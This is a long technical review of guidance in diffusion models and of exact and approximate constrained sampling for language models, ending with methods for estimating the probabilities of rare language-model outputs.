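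The recovery relies on the fresh noise that the stochastic sampler adds. A deterministic sampler adds none, and in this model, when each cluster has a standard deviation of 1, the displacement remains in the final sample. When Chidambaram and colleagues' equation is extended to 200 dimensions and solved for w = 3, the median sample is still about 1.3 standard deviations too far along the line. This is small compared with the distance between the clusters, but not compared with the variation within one.

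The theorem also requires clearly separated classes and a guidance strength that does not grow exponentially with d. Real image models don't seem to reach this ideal, since guidance visibly reduces their diversity. Pavasovic and colleagues acknowledge that a theory with exact scores cannot explain why guidance improves images in practice, and they suspect the benefit comes from errors in the learned scores.

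They propose a variant, power-law guidance, that multiplies the push by the size of the difference between the two scores, raised to a power α. A positive α weakens the push when the scores nearly agree. In the five-dimensional simulation, the variant increased the spread from 0.85 and 0.83 to 0.91 and 0.92. With a smaller EDM2 model on ImageNet, it improved FID from 2.29 to 1.93 and recall from 0.582 to 0.631. In one text-to-image model, FID improved but recall fell slightly.

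### Guidance for discrete tokens

Some diffusion models generate text or other discrete data by starting with every position masked and filling the positions in at random times. In these models, guidance multiplies rates instead of adding scores. The guided rate of each possible change is the conditional rate to the power 1 + w, times the unconditional rate to the power −w.

*What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (He, Rojas and Tao, 2025) proves that, when the model is exact, guidance on a single token samples the tilted distribution exactly. If no other class can produce the same tokens, the tilted distribution equals the conditional one at every guidance strength w. If classes share some tokens, guidance moves probability from the shared tokens to the ones unique to the requested class, and the probability of the shared tokens goes to zero as w grows.

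With two tokens, guidance generally no longer samples from the tilted distribution. Suppose each token is A or B, all four pairs are equally likely, and the condition rules out BB. The other three pairs should each have probability one third. But A is more common than B among these pairs, and guidance makes A more likely still in whichever position is filled first. Under He and colleagues' rates with w = 1, that first token is A 80% of the time instead of 67%. The final probabilities are 0.40 for AA and 0.30 each for AB and BA. As w grows, they approach 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25.

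The error comes from choosing tokens one at a time, as it does with masking in an ordinary language model. Guidance favours pairs in which each token by itself suggests that the condition holds.

### What remains open for rare classes

Chidambaram and colleagues study two equally likely classes, and Pavasovic and colleagues' calculations for two and four clusters also weight the clusters equally. When guidance targets a rare class instead, the other class already has a probability close to 1 while the sample is pure noise, so the push starts at nearly full strength and lasts longer than it does with equally likely classes.

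In the example with means of 1 and −1, suppose the prior probability of the positive class drops from one half to one in 100,000. At w = 3, the deterministic sampler's median output moves from 2.3 to about 6.5, although the median of the class itself is still 1. The tilted distribution also moves outwards and peaks at about 5.3. Most members of the rare class look like members of the common one, and guidance pushes samples toward the few that a classifier could assign to the rare class despite its low prior.

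The formula from He and colleagues allows for classes that are not equally common, and it gives the same effect exactly for a single token. Suppose 90% of a class's probability lies on tokens that one other class produces equally often. If the two classes are equally common, guidance at w = 1 reduces the share of these tokens from 90% to 82%. If the requested class has a prior probability of one in 100,000, the share falls to about 0.009%, so even modest guidance removes nearly everything typical of the class.

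High dimensionality can offset the distortion from guidance if the classes are far enough apart. *Understanding Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the high-dimensional work, argues for classes of any probability that once a sample is clearly inside one cluster, the other clusters contribute almost nothing to the score.

The rarer the class, the more clearly a sample must lie inside it. A prior of one in 100,000 counts against the class by 11.5 nats. With clusters of standard deviation 1 and centres √d from the origin, a typical finished sample provides 2d nats of evidence for its class. That is 400 nats in 200 dimensions, which easily outweighs the prior, but only 10 nats in five dimensions, which is not enough. The limit for a class of fixed probability also doesn't cover events that become exponentially rarer as the output grows, such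 as every sentence of a text satisfying a constraint.

Many rare events, such as the hottest Julys, lie at the edge of the ordinary cases instead of forming a separate cluster. In the earlier example of a standard normal number that must exceed 4, the tilted distribution equals the conditional one, whose median is 4.16. But solving the deterministic sampler's equation with exact scores and w = 1 gives a median of about 5.3, which is more extreme than 99.8% of samples from the conditional distribution. For the common event that the number exceeds 0, the same guidance moves the median only from 0.67 to 1.07, which is more extreme than about 72% of conditional samples. Adding thousands of independent normal coordinates would not change either result, because high dimension helps only if it separates the event from everything else.

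## Why do strongly guided samples become distorted or fool the classifier?

Even with exact scores, guidance pushes samples too far and reduces their variety. In real image models, strong guidance also makes samples oversaturated or misshapen. Much of this damage probably comes from errors in the learned scores or in the guiding classifier.

### Samples that never come back

Chidambaram and colleagues prove that strong enough guidance can send nearly every sample outside the range of the data, however small the score errors are. Their example uses the two classes from the previous section, one uniform between 1 and 2 and the other between −2 and −1. Both learned scores are exact up to a distant point R and wrong beyond it.

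The training loss gives such errors almost no weight because so few noised examples fall beyond R. If R is six standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution, only about one in a billion does.

Ordinary sampling would almost never reach R either. But strongly guided samples swing far past their class early in denoising, and only the score can pull them back. In this example both learned scores equal −x beyond R, so the guided score is

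(1 + w)(−x) − w(−x) = −x.

The sampler also expands the sample as it removes noise, and the expansion exactly offsets this pull, so the sample stops at R.

The theorem gives no practical limit on the guidance strength w. In this construction the samples end at (ln w)/32, which lies beyond the data only when w exceeds about 6 × 10^27. The evidence for ordinary strengths comes from simulation. Chidambaram and colleagues guided samples towards one of two squares, using scores estimated from random draws. At high strengths, some samples never returned to the square.

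Guidance can also enlarge errors in regions that training covers well. If the conditional score is off by e_c and the unconditional score by e_u, the guided score is off by

(1 + w) e_c − w e_u.

Guidance leaves an error unchanged if the conditional and unconditional scores share it. If the two scores have unrelated errors of equal size, guidance combines them into an error √((1 + w)² + w²) times as large, or about 10.6 times at w = 7. For a rare class, the network learns the conditional score from few examples and the unconditional score from many, so the two errors are less likely to match.

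### Errors that guidance activates

*Guidance-Induced Activation of Score Estimation Errors in Diffusion Models* (Luo, Yao and Li, 2026) describes another way in which guidance makes errors worse. At each point, a score error is an arrow that pushes samples in the wrong direction. Luo and colleagues split these arrows into two parts. One part changes the distribution by adding probability in some places and removing it from others. The other part only circulates probability, so that as much flows into every small region as flows out.

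For example, suppose a round, bell-shaped cloud of points is centred on the origin of a plane, and an error rotates every point by 10 degrees about the origin. Each point moves, but the cloud as a whole looks the same. If guidance has already shifted the cloud's centre to (3, 0), the same rotation moves the centre to about (2.95, 0.52), which makes the error visible.

The conditional and unconditional scores each contain a circulating error, which is harmless for samples that follow that score's own distribution. Strongly guided samples follow neither distribution, so both errors can affect them. Luo and colleagues call this error activation. It needs at least two dimensions, because nothing can circulate on a line, so it cannot explain Chidambaram and colleagues' one-dimensional example.

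Luo and colleagues measured the effect on a mixture of five equally likely bell curves in 20 dimensions, one of which was the target class. They added errors of both kinds to the exact scores, with the circulating kind making up 32% to 47% of the squared error. They computed the KL divergence between samples guided with the faulty scores and samples guided with exact scores at the same guidance strength, so the result excludes the distortion that guidance causes with exact scores.

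| Guidance strength w | KL divergence (nats) | Part due to circulating errors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.97 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 3.15 | 0.06 | 2% |
| 4 | 3.45 | 0.43 | 12% |
| 9 | 10.57 | 7.83 | 74% |
| 11 | 21.84 | 19.36 | 89% |

A mixture of skewed distributions gave similar results. The paper also proves that, for one family of bell-curve mixtures and errors, the share approaches 100% as guidance strength grows. But activation adds little at w = 2 and w = 4, so in this test it matters only under strong guidance. The errors were artificial, and no network was trained. The same table can't be calculated for a real image model because its exact scores are unknown.

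The theory suggests filtering the circulating part out of each score. An ordinary score network outputs an arrow for every noisy image, and nothing prevents these arrows from circulating. Luo and colleagues instead fit a function that assigns each noisy image a single number, and use its gradient as the score. A perfect fit would remove the circulating error and leave the rest unchanged. In a mixture of bell curves, samples guided with filtered scores closely matched those guided with scores that never contained circulating errors.

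They also filtered two pretrained models of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. Without guidance, the filter made almost no visible difference. At w = 6.5 and w = 9, the original samples were badly saturated and had lost much of their structure, while most filtered ones kept clearer outlines of aeroplanes, cars and animals. The theory predicts this, but the evidence is a visual comparison of pairs of images, two per class in the main comparison. The fitted filter may also have altered the other part of the error. Some saturation and background noise remained at the highest strengths, so activation is probably not the only cause.

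### Accurate classifiers with misleading gradients

Guidance by a separate classifier adds another source of error. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, often too small to notice, that changes a classifier's output. A common way to find one is to follow the gradient of the classifier's log-probability for the desired class, and classifier guidance adds the same kind of gradient at every denoising step.

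Small changes to an image can have a large effect on a classifier's output because an image has many pixels. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels is 196,608 numbers. Suppose a classifier computes the log-odds of "goldfinch" by adding up these numbers, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Changing every number by 0.5% of its range, in the direction of its weight, raises the log-odds by 9.8 and multiplies the odds by about 18,000. The picture would look almost the same. Denoising tends to remove these unnatural patterns, but strong guidance keeps adding them back.

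A classifier can have a very low training loss and still give bad gradients. Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026), in *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, prove this by adding a fine ripple to the true probability of a label:

classifier's probability = true probability × (1 + δ sin(n x₁)),

where x₁ is one coordinate of the input. If n is 1,000 and δ is 0.001, the probability changes by at most 0.1%. But the slope of the ripple is roughly nδ cos(n x₁), so the gradient of the log-probability can be off by about 1.

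Classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability they give to the correct label. Cross-entropy exceeds its lowest possible value by the average KL divergence between the true label probabilities and the classifier's. In a 50-dimensional test, Sahu and colleagues increased n from 10 to 1,000 and set δ to 1/n. The divergence fell from about 0.002 to 0.0000002, but the mean squared error of the gradient stayed at about 0.34. When they set δ to 1/√n, the divergence fell from about 0.02 to 0.002 and the mean squared error of the gradient rose from about 4 to 300.

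They also prove that low cross-entropy is enough if the classifier is smooth. The data must be bounded, and the classifier's gradient and curvature must stay within limits that the true probabilities obey. If the average KL divergence is then ε², the mean squared error of the gradient is at most about

C × d × ε / (σ² × P(y)),

where C is a constant, d is the number of dimensions, σ² is the noise variance and P(y) is the probability of the label. (The full bound also has logarithmic factors.) Halving this bound takes a fourfold reduction in the divergence, and no better rate is possible in general. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that typical deep networks may not satisfy one of the smoothness conditions.

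The guarantee is weakest for rare labels. It applies only if ε is at most P(y)/√2, so the average divergence can be at most 0.125 nats for a label with probability one half, and at most 5 × 10^-11 nats for a label with probability one in 100,000. Like a generative model's training loss, the divergence is an average over all inputs, so mistakes near a rare class hardly affect it. The bound on the final sampling error also has P(y)^(1 + w) in the denominator. For the one-in-100,000 label, raising w from 0 to 3 shrinks that denominator by a factor of 10^15. The actual error may be far smaller, but the bound is too large to guarantee accurate samples.

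Smoothness also seemed to help in practice. Sahu and colleagues trained two classifiers on noisy handwritten digits, one with smooth activation functions and one with functions that have sharp corners. Their accuracies (86.7% and 86.1%) and cross-entropy losses were almost equal, but a third classifier recognised more of the digits generated with the smooth one. The test compared only one pair of classifiers, and recognisable digits aren't necessarily realistic or varied.

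### Why it matters what the network predicts

Those results concern classifiers trained on noisy images. Training-free guidance instead uses an existing classifier trained only on clean images. At each step, the diffusion model estimates the clean image, the classifier evaluates this estimate, and the gradient passes back through the estimate to the noisy image. If the estimate is inaccurate, the gradient guides the sample poorly.

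Lee and Lee (2026), in *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold*, argue that the quality of the estimate depends on what the network learned to predict. In the models they study, a noisy image is

z = t × clean image + (1 − t) × noise,

with t rising from 0 to 1 during generation. Some networks predict the noise. Others predict the velocity, which is the clean image minus the noise, or the clean image itself. A network that predicts noise has to recover the clean image by subtracting (1 − t) × noise from z and dividing by t. This multiplies its prediction error by (1 − t)/t, which is 19 when t is 0.05. For velocity the factor is 1 − t, or 0.95, and for a clean-image prediction it is 1.

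The factor for noise grows without limit as t approaches 0, and Lee and Lee cite evidence that the network's error in predicting noise does not shrink fast enough to offset this. Velocity prediction has a smaller factor than clean-image prediction, so the argument that clean-image prediction is better rests on the errors themselves. Real images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, whereas noise varies independently in every pixel. A network that has to predict noise, even as part of a velocity, therefore has a harder task in high dimensions.

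Lee and Lee tested this on points scattered closely around two crossing lines, embedded in spaces of up to 512 dimensions. They trained the same network on each target and used a classifier to guide samples towards one of the lines. They counted a sample as on-manifold if its distance from that line was within the range that covers 95% of real points. The table gives the results in 512 dimensions.

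| Network predicts | On-manifold | Classified as the target |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.5% | 56.6% |
| Velocity | 21.5% | 87.3% |
| Clean data | 93.3% | 100% |

The ranking is clear, but the exact rates are less certain because they come from one training run per setting, and the clean-data rate was only 72.4% in 128 dimensions. Some of the gap may also have little to do with the classifier. Lee and Lee cite an earlier comparison in which an image model that predicted noise directly in pixels had an FID of 372, against 8.6 for the same architecture predicting clean images.

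### Guided birds and a second classifier

Their larger test used 143 bird species from 30 broader ImageNet classes. Classifier-free guidance steered each image towards the broad class, a separate classifier steered it towards the species, and a different classifier evaluated the result. For each setting, they generated 9,152 images and measured their FID against real bird photographs, which they call Child FID (lower is better). Child FID pools all the species, so it can be used to detect images that don't look like real birds, but not birds of the wrong species.

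The table compares three models at the strengths where the judging classifier recognised about 26.6% of the images as the intended species.

| Model | Predicts | Child FID before species guidance | Child FID at 26.6% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | Noise | 42.8 | 38.1 |
| SiT | Velocity | 41.6 | 34.7 |
| JiT-H | Clean image | 41.0 | 32.9 |

At equal accuracy, DiT and JiT-H differ by 5.2 points, but they already differed by 1.8 points before the species classifier was used. They also have different architectures, and JiT-H works directly on pixels while DiT works on a compressed version of the image. DiT and SiT are a fairer comparison because they share an architecture and a compression method, and their gap grew from 1.2 to 3.4 points. Model size does not explain the advantage of clean-image prediction, since a JiT model with 131 million parameters reached 31.3, while DiT, with 675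 million, never got below 36.7.

DiT's main fault in this test seems to have been repetition. Under strong guidance, many of its birds had similar poses and dark backgrounds, and its recall was about 0.49, compared with up to 0.59 for JiT-H. Yet DiT had the highest precision, the share of generated images that resemble real ones, so it more likely produced a narrow set of plausible images than left the manifold. PixelFlow, which predicts velocity in pixels, came closer to leaving it. Its Child FID improved from 44.1 to 36.2 under moderate guidance, then worsened to 47.7, and its accuracy also fell.

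### Why accuracy alone rewards the wrong samples

A classifier has to give every input some label, including inputs unlike anything in its training data. The region it labels "goldfinch" therefore extends far beyond images of real goldfinches, and any image in that region counts as correct when accuracy is measured. In the 512-dimensional test, the classifier accepted 87.3% of the velocity network's samples, but only 21.5% of all its samples were on the manifold, so at least 65.8% were accepted despite being off it.

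High classifier accuracy can be a sign of unfaithful sampling. If a classifier recognises 90% of real goldfinches, faithful samples should also score about 90%. A sampler that scores 99% must be leaving out some hard-to-recognise goldfinches or adding features that raise the classifier's score. Picking the highest-scoring images from a large batch can exploit a classifier in the same way.

Scoring samples with a second classifier is a stricter test, because a pattern that fools the guiding classifier may not fool another. But classifiers with similar training can share weaknesses. Lee and Lee surveyed 17 papers on guidance that needs no extra training. Only two reported precision and recall, and at least four were at high risk of circular evaluation. One of those four, FreeDoM, used the same networks to steer the images and to score them.

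Lee and Lee's experiment on artistic style shows that guidance can raise a score while making the images less like what the user wants. They steered DiT's images towards the styles of paintings and measured how well the styles matched. DiT matched the styles best at the highest guidance strength, but a separate classifier could then identify the original subject in only 1.5% of the images, down from 89% without style guidance. JiT-H matched the styles slightly better, and the subject remained recognisable in 49.5% of its images.

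If guidance produces a realistic image that misses the target, the user can discard it and try again. A distorted image that the classifier accepts is worse because the check doesn't catch the failure.

### Which remedies restore the conditional distribution?

The simplest remedy is weaker guidance. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest using the highest strength at which samples move steadily towards their class without swinging out and back, which was w = 3 for both the squares and handwritten digits. This rule did not work for ImageNet photographs, so they instead used the highest strength that produced no pixel values outside the valid range, which was w = 4. Stronger guidance produced visible oddities. They judged the results by eye, and both rules are meant to produce good-looking samples. For a model that takes the condition as an input, only w = 0 gives the model's own conditional distribution.

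Limiting guidance to an interval of noise levels avoids the noisiest steps, where the push is strongest and least accurate. In the ImageNet test by Moufad and colleagues, this improved both FID and recall, so the samples looked better and regained some diversity. It still favours clear-cut examples of a class. It also suits classifier-free guidance better than guidance by an external classifier, because in classifier-free guidance the conditional score continues to steer the sample while the extra push is off. An external classifier may be the only thing steering towards the species, and Lee and Lee argue that it must act from the earliest steps to work.

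Other methods change the update itself. According to Luo and colleagues, dynamic thresholding clips and rescales the estimated clean image to limit extreme values, and Adaptive Projected Guidance weakens the part of the push associated with oversaturation. A third method, CFG++, changes the sampling step to keep samples closer to the manifold. Clipping and projection can prevent garish colours, but neither can restore the correct proportions of ordinary and unusual images. CFG++ may keep samples realistic, but realistic samples can still have the wrong proportions. Lee and Lee point out that the paper introducing CFG++ reported neither precision nor recall.

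Filtered scores and clean-image prediction reduce the errors that guidance amplifies, but they can't recover the conditional distribution, because strong guidance distorts it even without those errors.

Autoguidance replaces the unconditional model with a weaker version of the main model. Suppose both models receive the same condition, the main model's score is off by e, and the weaker model makes the same error k times as large. The guided score is then off by

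(1 + w) e − w k e = (1 + w − wk) e,

which is zero when w = 1/(k − 1). If the weaker model's errors are exactly twice as large, w = 1 cancels them and recovers the data conditional. In practice, the two models' errors will match only partly, and any mismatch adds new errors that grow with w. If the main model were already exact, autoguidance could only make it worse.

Weighting the samples is the most dependable way to correct the effect of steering. The Feynman–Kac corrections that Luo and colleagues mention do this for chosen combinations of the conditional and unconditional distributions, much as DireSMC does for rare events. With enough particles, such methods can sample the model's tilted distribution. This equals the model's conditional distribution when w = 0 or when the output alone determines whether the condition holds. The weights correct for a misleading gradient if the classifier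 only steers and a separate, reliable check defines the event. If the same classifier also defines the event, images that fool it will remain among the samples.

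## How can a language model be made to produce rare text without distortion?

Developers can force a language model to obey a rule by masking every token that would break it, but masking changes how often each permitted text appears. Suppose a text has two tokens. The model makes the first token A with probability 90% and B with probability 10%, and the rule allows either. The rule restricts only the second token. After A, the permitted endings have a total probability of 0.001, and after B they have a total probability of 0.5. So

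p(E) = 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0509.

Texts that start with A contribute only 0.0009 to the total probability of the texts the rule allows, so they make up 1.8% of the model's conditional distribution. A masking sampler picks A 90% of the time, because the rule forbids nothing at the first token. It then has to finish with one of the endings that the model almost never produces after A.

### Why masking distorts

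At each step i, let mᵢ be the total probability that the model gives to the permitted tokens. Masking divides the probability of each permitted token by mᵢ, so it produces a finished text x with probability

p(x) / (m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ).

The model conditional instead divides p(x) by p(E), which is the same for every permitted text. Masking therefore favours texts during which the model gave a lot of probability to forbidden tokens. In the example, the product is 0.001 for texts that start with A and 0.5 for texts that start with B, so masking makes the A texts 500 times too common relative to the B texts.

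*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula for pairs of texts and gives a real example. A programmer using version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine learning library, needs the function that computes the rank of a matrix. The model assigns a probability of 57.44% to "matrix_rank", which this version no longer has, 19.21% to its replacement, "linalg.matrix_rank", and 0.20% to an unrelated function, "matrix_power". Several valid names begin with "matrix", so masking allows the sampler to start with "matrix" and blocks "rank" only afterwards. The sampler then returns "matrix_power" 57.70% of the time and the right function 20.12% of the time, although the model considered the right function 96 times as likely as "matrix_power".

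To avoid the distortion, a sampler would need the h-transform from the section on sampling costs, which multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the text ends up permitted after that token. At the first token, it gives A a weight of 0.9 × 0.001 and B a weight of 0.1 × 0.5, which are the correct proportions. A grammar checker can determine whether this chance is zero, but not how large it is. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026) notes that even for simple rules, the exact chance depends on totals over all possible continuations, which language models don't provide.

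A user can also keep the masked texts and give each one an importance weight equal to the product of its m's. The average weight is an unbiased estimate of p(E), as long as masked generation always ends. In the example, about a tenth of the masked texts carry nearly all the weight, so 1,000 masked texts are equivalent to about 104 draws from the model conditional. Filtering 1,000 ordinary drafts would give about 51. The weights can vary far more for long texts, and a few texts may carry most of the weight.

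### Rejection that remembers dead ends

Filtering is exact but slow. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B for test files for the SQLite database, and only 2 of 500 drafts satisfied their grammar.

Parys and colleagues propose Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling (CARS) to speed up rejection sampling. CARS still draws whole drafts and rejects the invalid ones, but it also uses each draft to avoid invalid text in later ones. At each position in a draft, a grammar checker lists all the tokens that would break the rule there. CARS stores these invalid continuations in a tree and removes their probability from later drafts. This removes only invalid texts and preserves the relative probabilities of the rest, so every accepted draft, including the first, is an exact sample from the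 model's distribution conditioned on the rule.

In the two-token example, filtering accepts 5% of drafts. If the first draft starts with A, CARS removes all the forbidden endings after A, which have a total probability of 0.8991. This leaves 0.1009, so the next draft starts with A less than 1% of the time and is valid about half the time. Once a draft has also started with B, CARS never rejects again. An older method, adaptive rejection sampling, removes only the text that failed or its shortest invalid beginning. In one task, only one of 128,256 tokens was allowed first, and CARS ruled out all the others with one query to the grammar checker.

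Li and colleagues propose AdapTrack, which backtracks partway through a text instead of starting again. In the PyTorch case, ruling out "rank" lowers the correct probability of having started with "matrix" from 60.46% to 0.55%. AdapTrack therefore keeps "matrix" with probability 0.91% and otherwise replaces it with another first token. Li and colleagues prove that at every stage the draft follows the model's distribution given the dead ends found so far. In the two-token example, the method returns A 1.8% of the time, which is the correct rate.

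The gain in quality depends on how often masking leads the model into such traps. On programming problems that Li and colleagues built to contain them, AdapTrack produced up to 361% more correct function calls than masking. The improvement was at most 39% on real code with similar issues, and at most 8% on two general programming benchmarks.

Parys and colleagues compared several methods on 1,034 questions that Llama-3.1-8B had to translate into database queries. A query counted as correct if it returned the right data.

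| Method | Texts generated per question | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 1.00 | 52.5% |
| Filtering | 2.06 | 57.6% |
| Adaptive rejection | 1.39 | 57.4% |
| CARS | 1.11 | 57.8% |
| Markov chain, 10 steps | 10.00 | 56.9% |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, 10 particles | 10.00 | 56.7% |

The three exact methods sample the same distribution and, as expected, their accuracies agree to within the variation between trials. Masking is about five percentage points less accurate. Filtering accepts about half the drafts, so valid queries aren't rare here.

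CARS saves more drafts when valid text is less common. It needed 440 drafts to get 100 valid XML files for software testing, while neither filtering nor adaptive rejection got 100 within 2,000 drafts. For molecules written as strings of letters, CARS needed 183 drafts on average, compared with 793 for filtering. A separate chemistry program could read 87% of the molecules from CARS and 70% of those from masking, although both figures varied a lot.

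Closing off dead ends reduces the number of attempts only if later drafts would have reached the same ones. Suppose the rule requires one particular word at position 20, and the model gives that word a probability of 0.001 whatever came before. Two drafts will rarely share the same first 19 words, so each draft closes off a branch that later drafts would probably not have entered, and the acceptance rate stays near one in 1,000. In one SQL test, no exact method produced 100 valid files in 2,000 attempts with the Qwen models. Parys and colleagues recommend approximate methods for such cases.

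### Markov chains that start from masked text

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues begin with a masked text and improve it step by step. Each step cuts the current text x at a random point, writes a new ending with masking, and accepts the new text y with probability

min( 1, [p(y) × q(x | y)] / [p(x) × q(y | x)] ),

where q(y | x) is the probability of proposing y from x. The unknown p(E) cancels out of this ratio. Every text along the way is valid, and as the number of steps grows, the distribution of the current text approaches the model conditional.

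The simplest version, Restart, always rewrites the text from the beginning. It accepts the new text with probability equal to the new text's importance weight divided by the old text's, capped at 1. In the two-token example, it always accepts a move from A to B and accepts a move from B to A one time in 500. The share of A falls from 90% at the start to 32% after 10 steps and 2.2% after 50. The chain eventually converges to the target distribution, but its output doesn't show when it has done so. The longest chain in these tests ran for ten steps.

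Both research groups estimate the remaining distortion indirectly, by computing the KL divergence from a set of generated samples, usually 100, to the *unconstrained* model. As the first section showed, this is the divergence to the model conditional plus the constant −log p(E), so if they knew each sampler's full distribution, the correct sampler would have the lowest value. On a set of program-writing problems, Restart's divergence after ten steps was about a fifth of masking's. For the database queries, masking's divergence was 3.2 times that of CARS, and the divergences of the Markov chain and sequential Monte Carlo were each about twice that of CARS.

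These ratios are hard to interpret because they include the constant, so they are not ratios of distances from the model conditional. A hundred long texts are also likely to all be different, in which case the measure depends only on how probable they are under the model. A sampler that returned only the most probable valid texts could then score better than an exact one. The case for CARS rests on its proof of exactness, and the measured divergences only roughly indicate how far the other methods are from exact sampling.

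Performance in software testing is also an imperfect guide to distortion. Testers often use fuzzing, which runs a program on many automatically varied inputs to see how much of its code they reach. Starting from files that the Markov chain produced, a fuzzer reached up to 33.7% of SQLite's code branches, compared with 28.3% from masked files. But of the three versions of the chain tested, the one that reached the most branches also had the highest divergence. In the XML test by Parys and colleagues, files from CARS reached about 7,985 lines of code, those from the Markov chain 7,965 and those from masking 7,115. Correcting most of the distortion clearly helped, but fuzzing may benefit from more variety than the model conditional offers.

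### Sequential Monte Carlo for grammar

Sequential Monte Carlo suits text well because its particles can be half-written texts, which the method extends one token at a time.

Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference*, use it to write sentences with a given syntax tree. The user supplies the tree with blanks for the words, and a trained tagger estimates the probability that a sentence has that structure. The target is a tilted distribution, in which each sentence's probability under the language model is multiplied by the tagger's estimate. Given a tree that fits "There is always a chance", GPT-4 wrote a sentence ending in "a big problem", whose extra adjective breaks the structure, while the new method produced the correct form. Across their tests, the method raised the score for matching the requested trees (out of 100) from 12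 to about 93 for GPT2-large and from 35 to about 93 for Llama3-8B, without making the text less fluent.

As with DireSMC, a poor guess at an unfinished text's chance of success makes the method less efficient but doesn't change its target. However, if the guess is zero for a text that could still have succeeded, the method never produces that text, however many particles it uses. The tagger's mistakes also remain, since its estimates define the target.

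*Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to chatbots for people learning English. A reply might have to contain "enjoy" followed by a verb ending in -ing. One short program makes a quick check after each token, such as whether "enjoy" has appeared, and another parses the finished reply. A model with 0.5 billion parameters produced the required construction 58% of the time with one particle and 98% of the time with eight. The best earlier result was 96%, from a model 140 times as large.

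Adding conditions makes the event rarer, so the method needs more particles to maintain its success rate. When the same small model could use only words that beginners know, its success rate with four particles fell from 95% to 85%, but eight particles raised it to 94%. In a harder test with up to six constructions at once, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 49% of the time with one particle and 78% with 32. The replies became slightly less appropriate, with a rating of 3.94 instead of 4.12. With 32 particles, this model wrote 60 words a minute in the earlier test, which is slower than learners read.

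McCurdy and colleagues always keep the reply with the largest weight, whereas a faithful sampler would pick one at random in proportion to weight, so these success rates don't show that the replies are faithful to the model conditional. In the two-token example, keeping the heaviest of 100 masked texts would return A about once in 38,000 times instead of 1.8% of the time. This matters little to a tutor, who needs only one good reply, but it would mislead someone studying the model's typical replies.

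### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model starts with every position blank and fills in several at each step. It predicts a separate distribution for each blank and samples them independently, so checking each token separately does not guarantee that the whole output is valid. For example, if the output must be a number such as "1." or ".1", either position may contain a decimal point, and independent choices can produce "..".

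Dang and Ermon (2026), in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, solve this problem within each step. They write the rule as a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads a text token by token, moves between a fixed number of states and accepts the text if it finishes in an approved state. The method works backwards from the last position and computes, for every position and state, the total probability of the endings that the automaton would accept. This is the h that an ordinary language model can't supply, and it can be computed here because the tokens are independent within a step. The method then uses these totals to sample the whole text, and every sample obeys the rule.

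The basic procedure, which moves through the text one position at a time, more than doubled the running time. A version that repeatedly splits the text in half and handles the halves in parallel increased it by only 4%.

Sampling exactly within each step doesn't produce the conditional distribution of the whole model, which Dang and Ermon call intractable. In the two-token example, suppose the only permitted ending is a full stop. At the first step, the model predicts A as the first token with probability 90% and, separately, a full stop as the second with probability 5.09%. Imposing the rule makes the full stop certain but leaves A at 90%. If the sampler fills both positions at this step, it makes the same error as masking. If it fills in only the full stop, the model predicts the first token again with the ending known, and an exact model then gives A a probability of 1.8%.

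The order of filling therefore matters. Dang and Ermon's method starts with the positions that are most certain once the rule is imposed, which in this example means the full stop. For one set of function calls in Python format, this ordering raised the accuracy of the model Dream-7B to 69.7%, compared with 61.5% when certainty was measured without the rule. On another set, in a different format, the ordering slightly lowered accuracy.

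Constraints helped most when tokens were drawn at random. They raised Dream-7B's accuracy on JSON function calls from 22.3% to 69.0% with random draws, and from 63.9% to 71.5% when the model always took the most probable tokens. On school mathematics problems, accuracy with the most probable tokens barely changed. Accuracy reached 100% on a number puzzle, but there the constraint itself required the right answer. Dang and Ermon did not measure how far the samples were from the model's conditional distribution, so the results show that the outputs were useful but not that they were faithful.

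The choice of automaton can also introduce distortion. For database queries, the researchers used a more compact kind of automaton that can accept the same text by several paths. A text with two paths gets twice the weight of an equally probable text with one.

### How rare is a given output?

Someone who wants to know whether a model will misbehave once in a billion uses needs an estimate of the probability more than a sample of the misbehavior. Wu and Hilton (2025) study a controlled version of this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They draw each input token independently from a simple distribution, such as hexadecimal characters or common Spanish tokens, and estimate how often the model's next token will be a particular target. The model always outputs its most probable next token, so only the input is random.

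The researchers tested three small models with one, two and four layers. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to get reference probabilities, and picked targets with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs of the model. With so few runs, ordinary sampling will probably miss even the most common targets.

Two methods use importance sampling to search for inputs that produce the target. The first uses gradients to find which tokens raise the target's score, then makes those tokens more common at each position independently, so it misses combinations, such as a target that appears only when the last two input tokens are the same. The second handles combinations by taking a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time, and it did better on the largest model. Both methods usually return an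 estimate of zero if they never find an input that produces the target.

The other two methods avoid the search by extrapolating from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Quadratic Logit Decomposition records the activations just before the output layer for many random inputs and splits each into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part and counts how many combinations would produce the target. This turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. The method assumes the two parts are independent, but the procedure only ensures that they are uncorrelated. The other method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. It was barely better than giving the same answer for every target.

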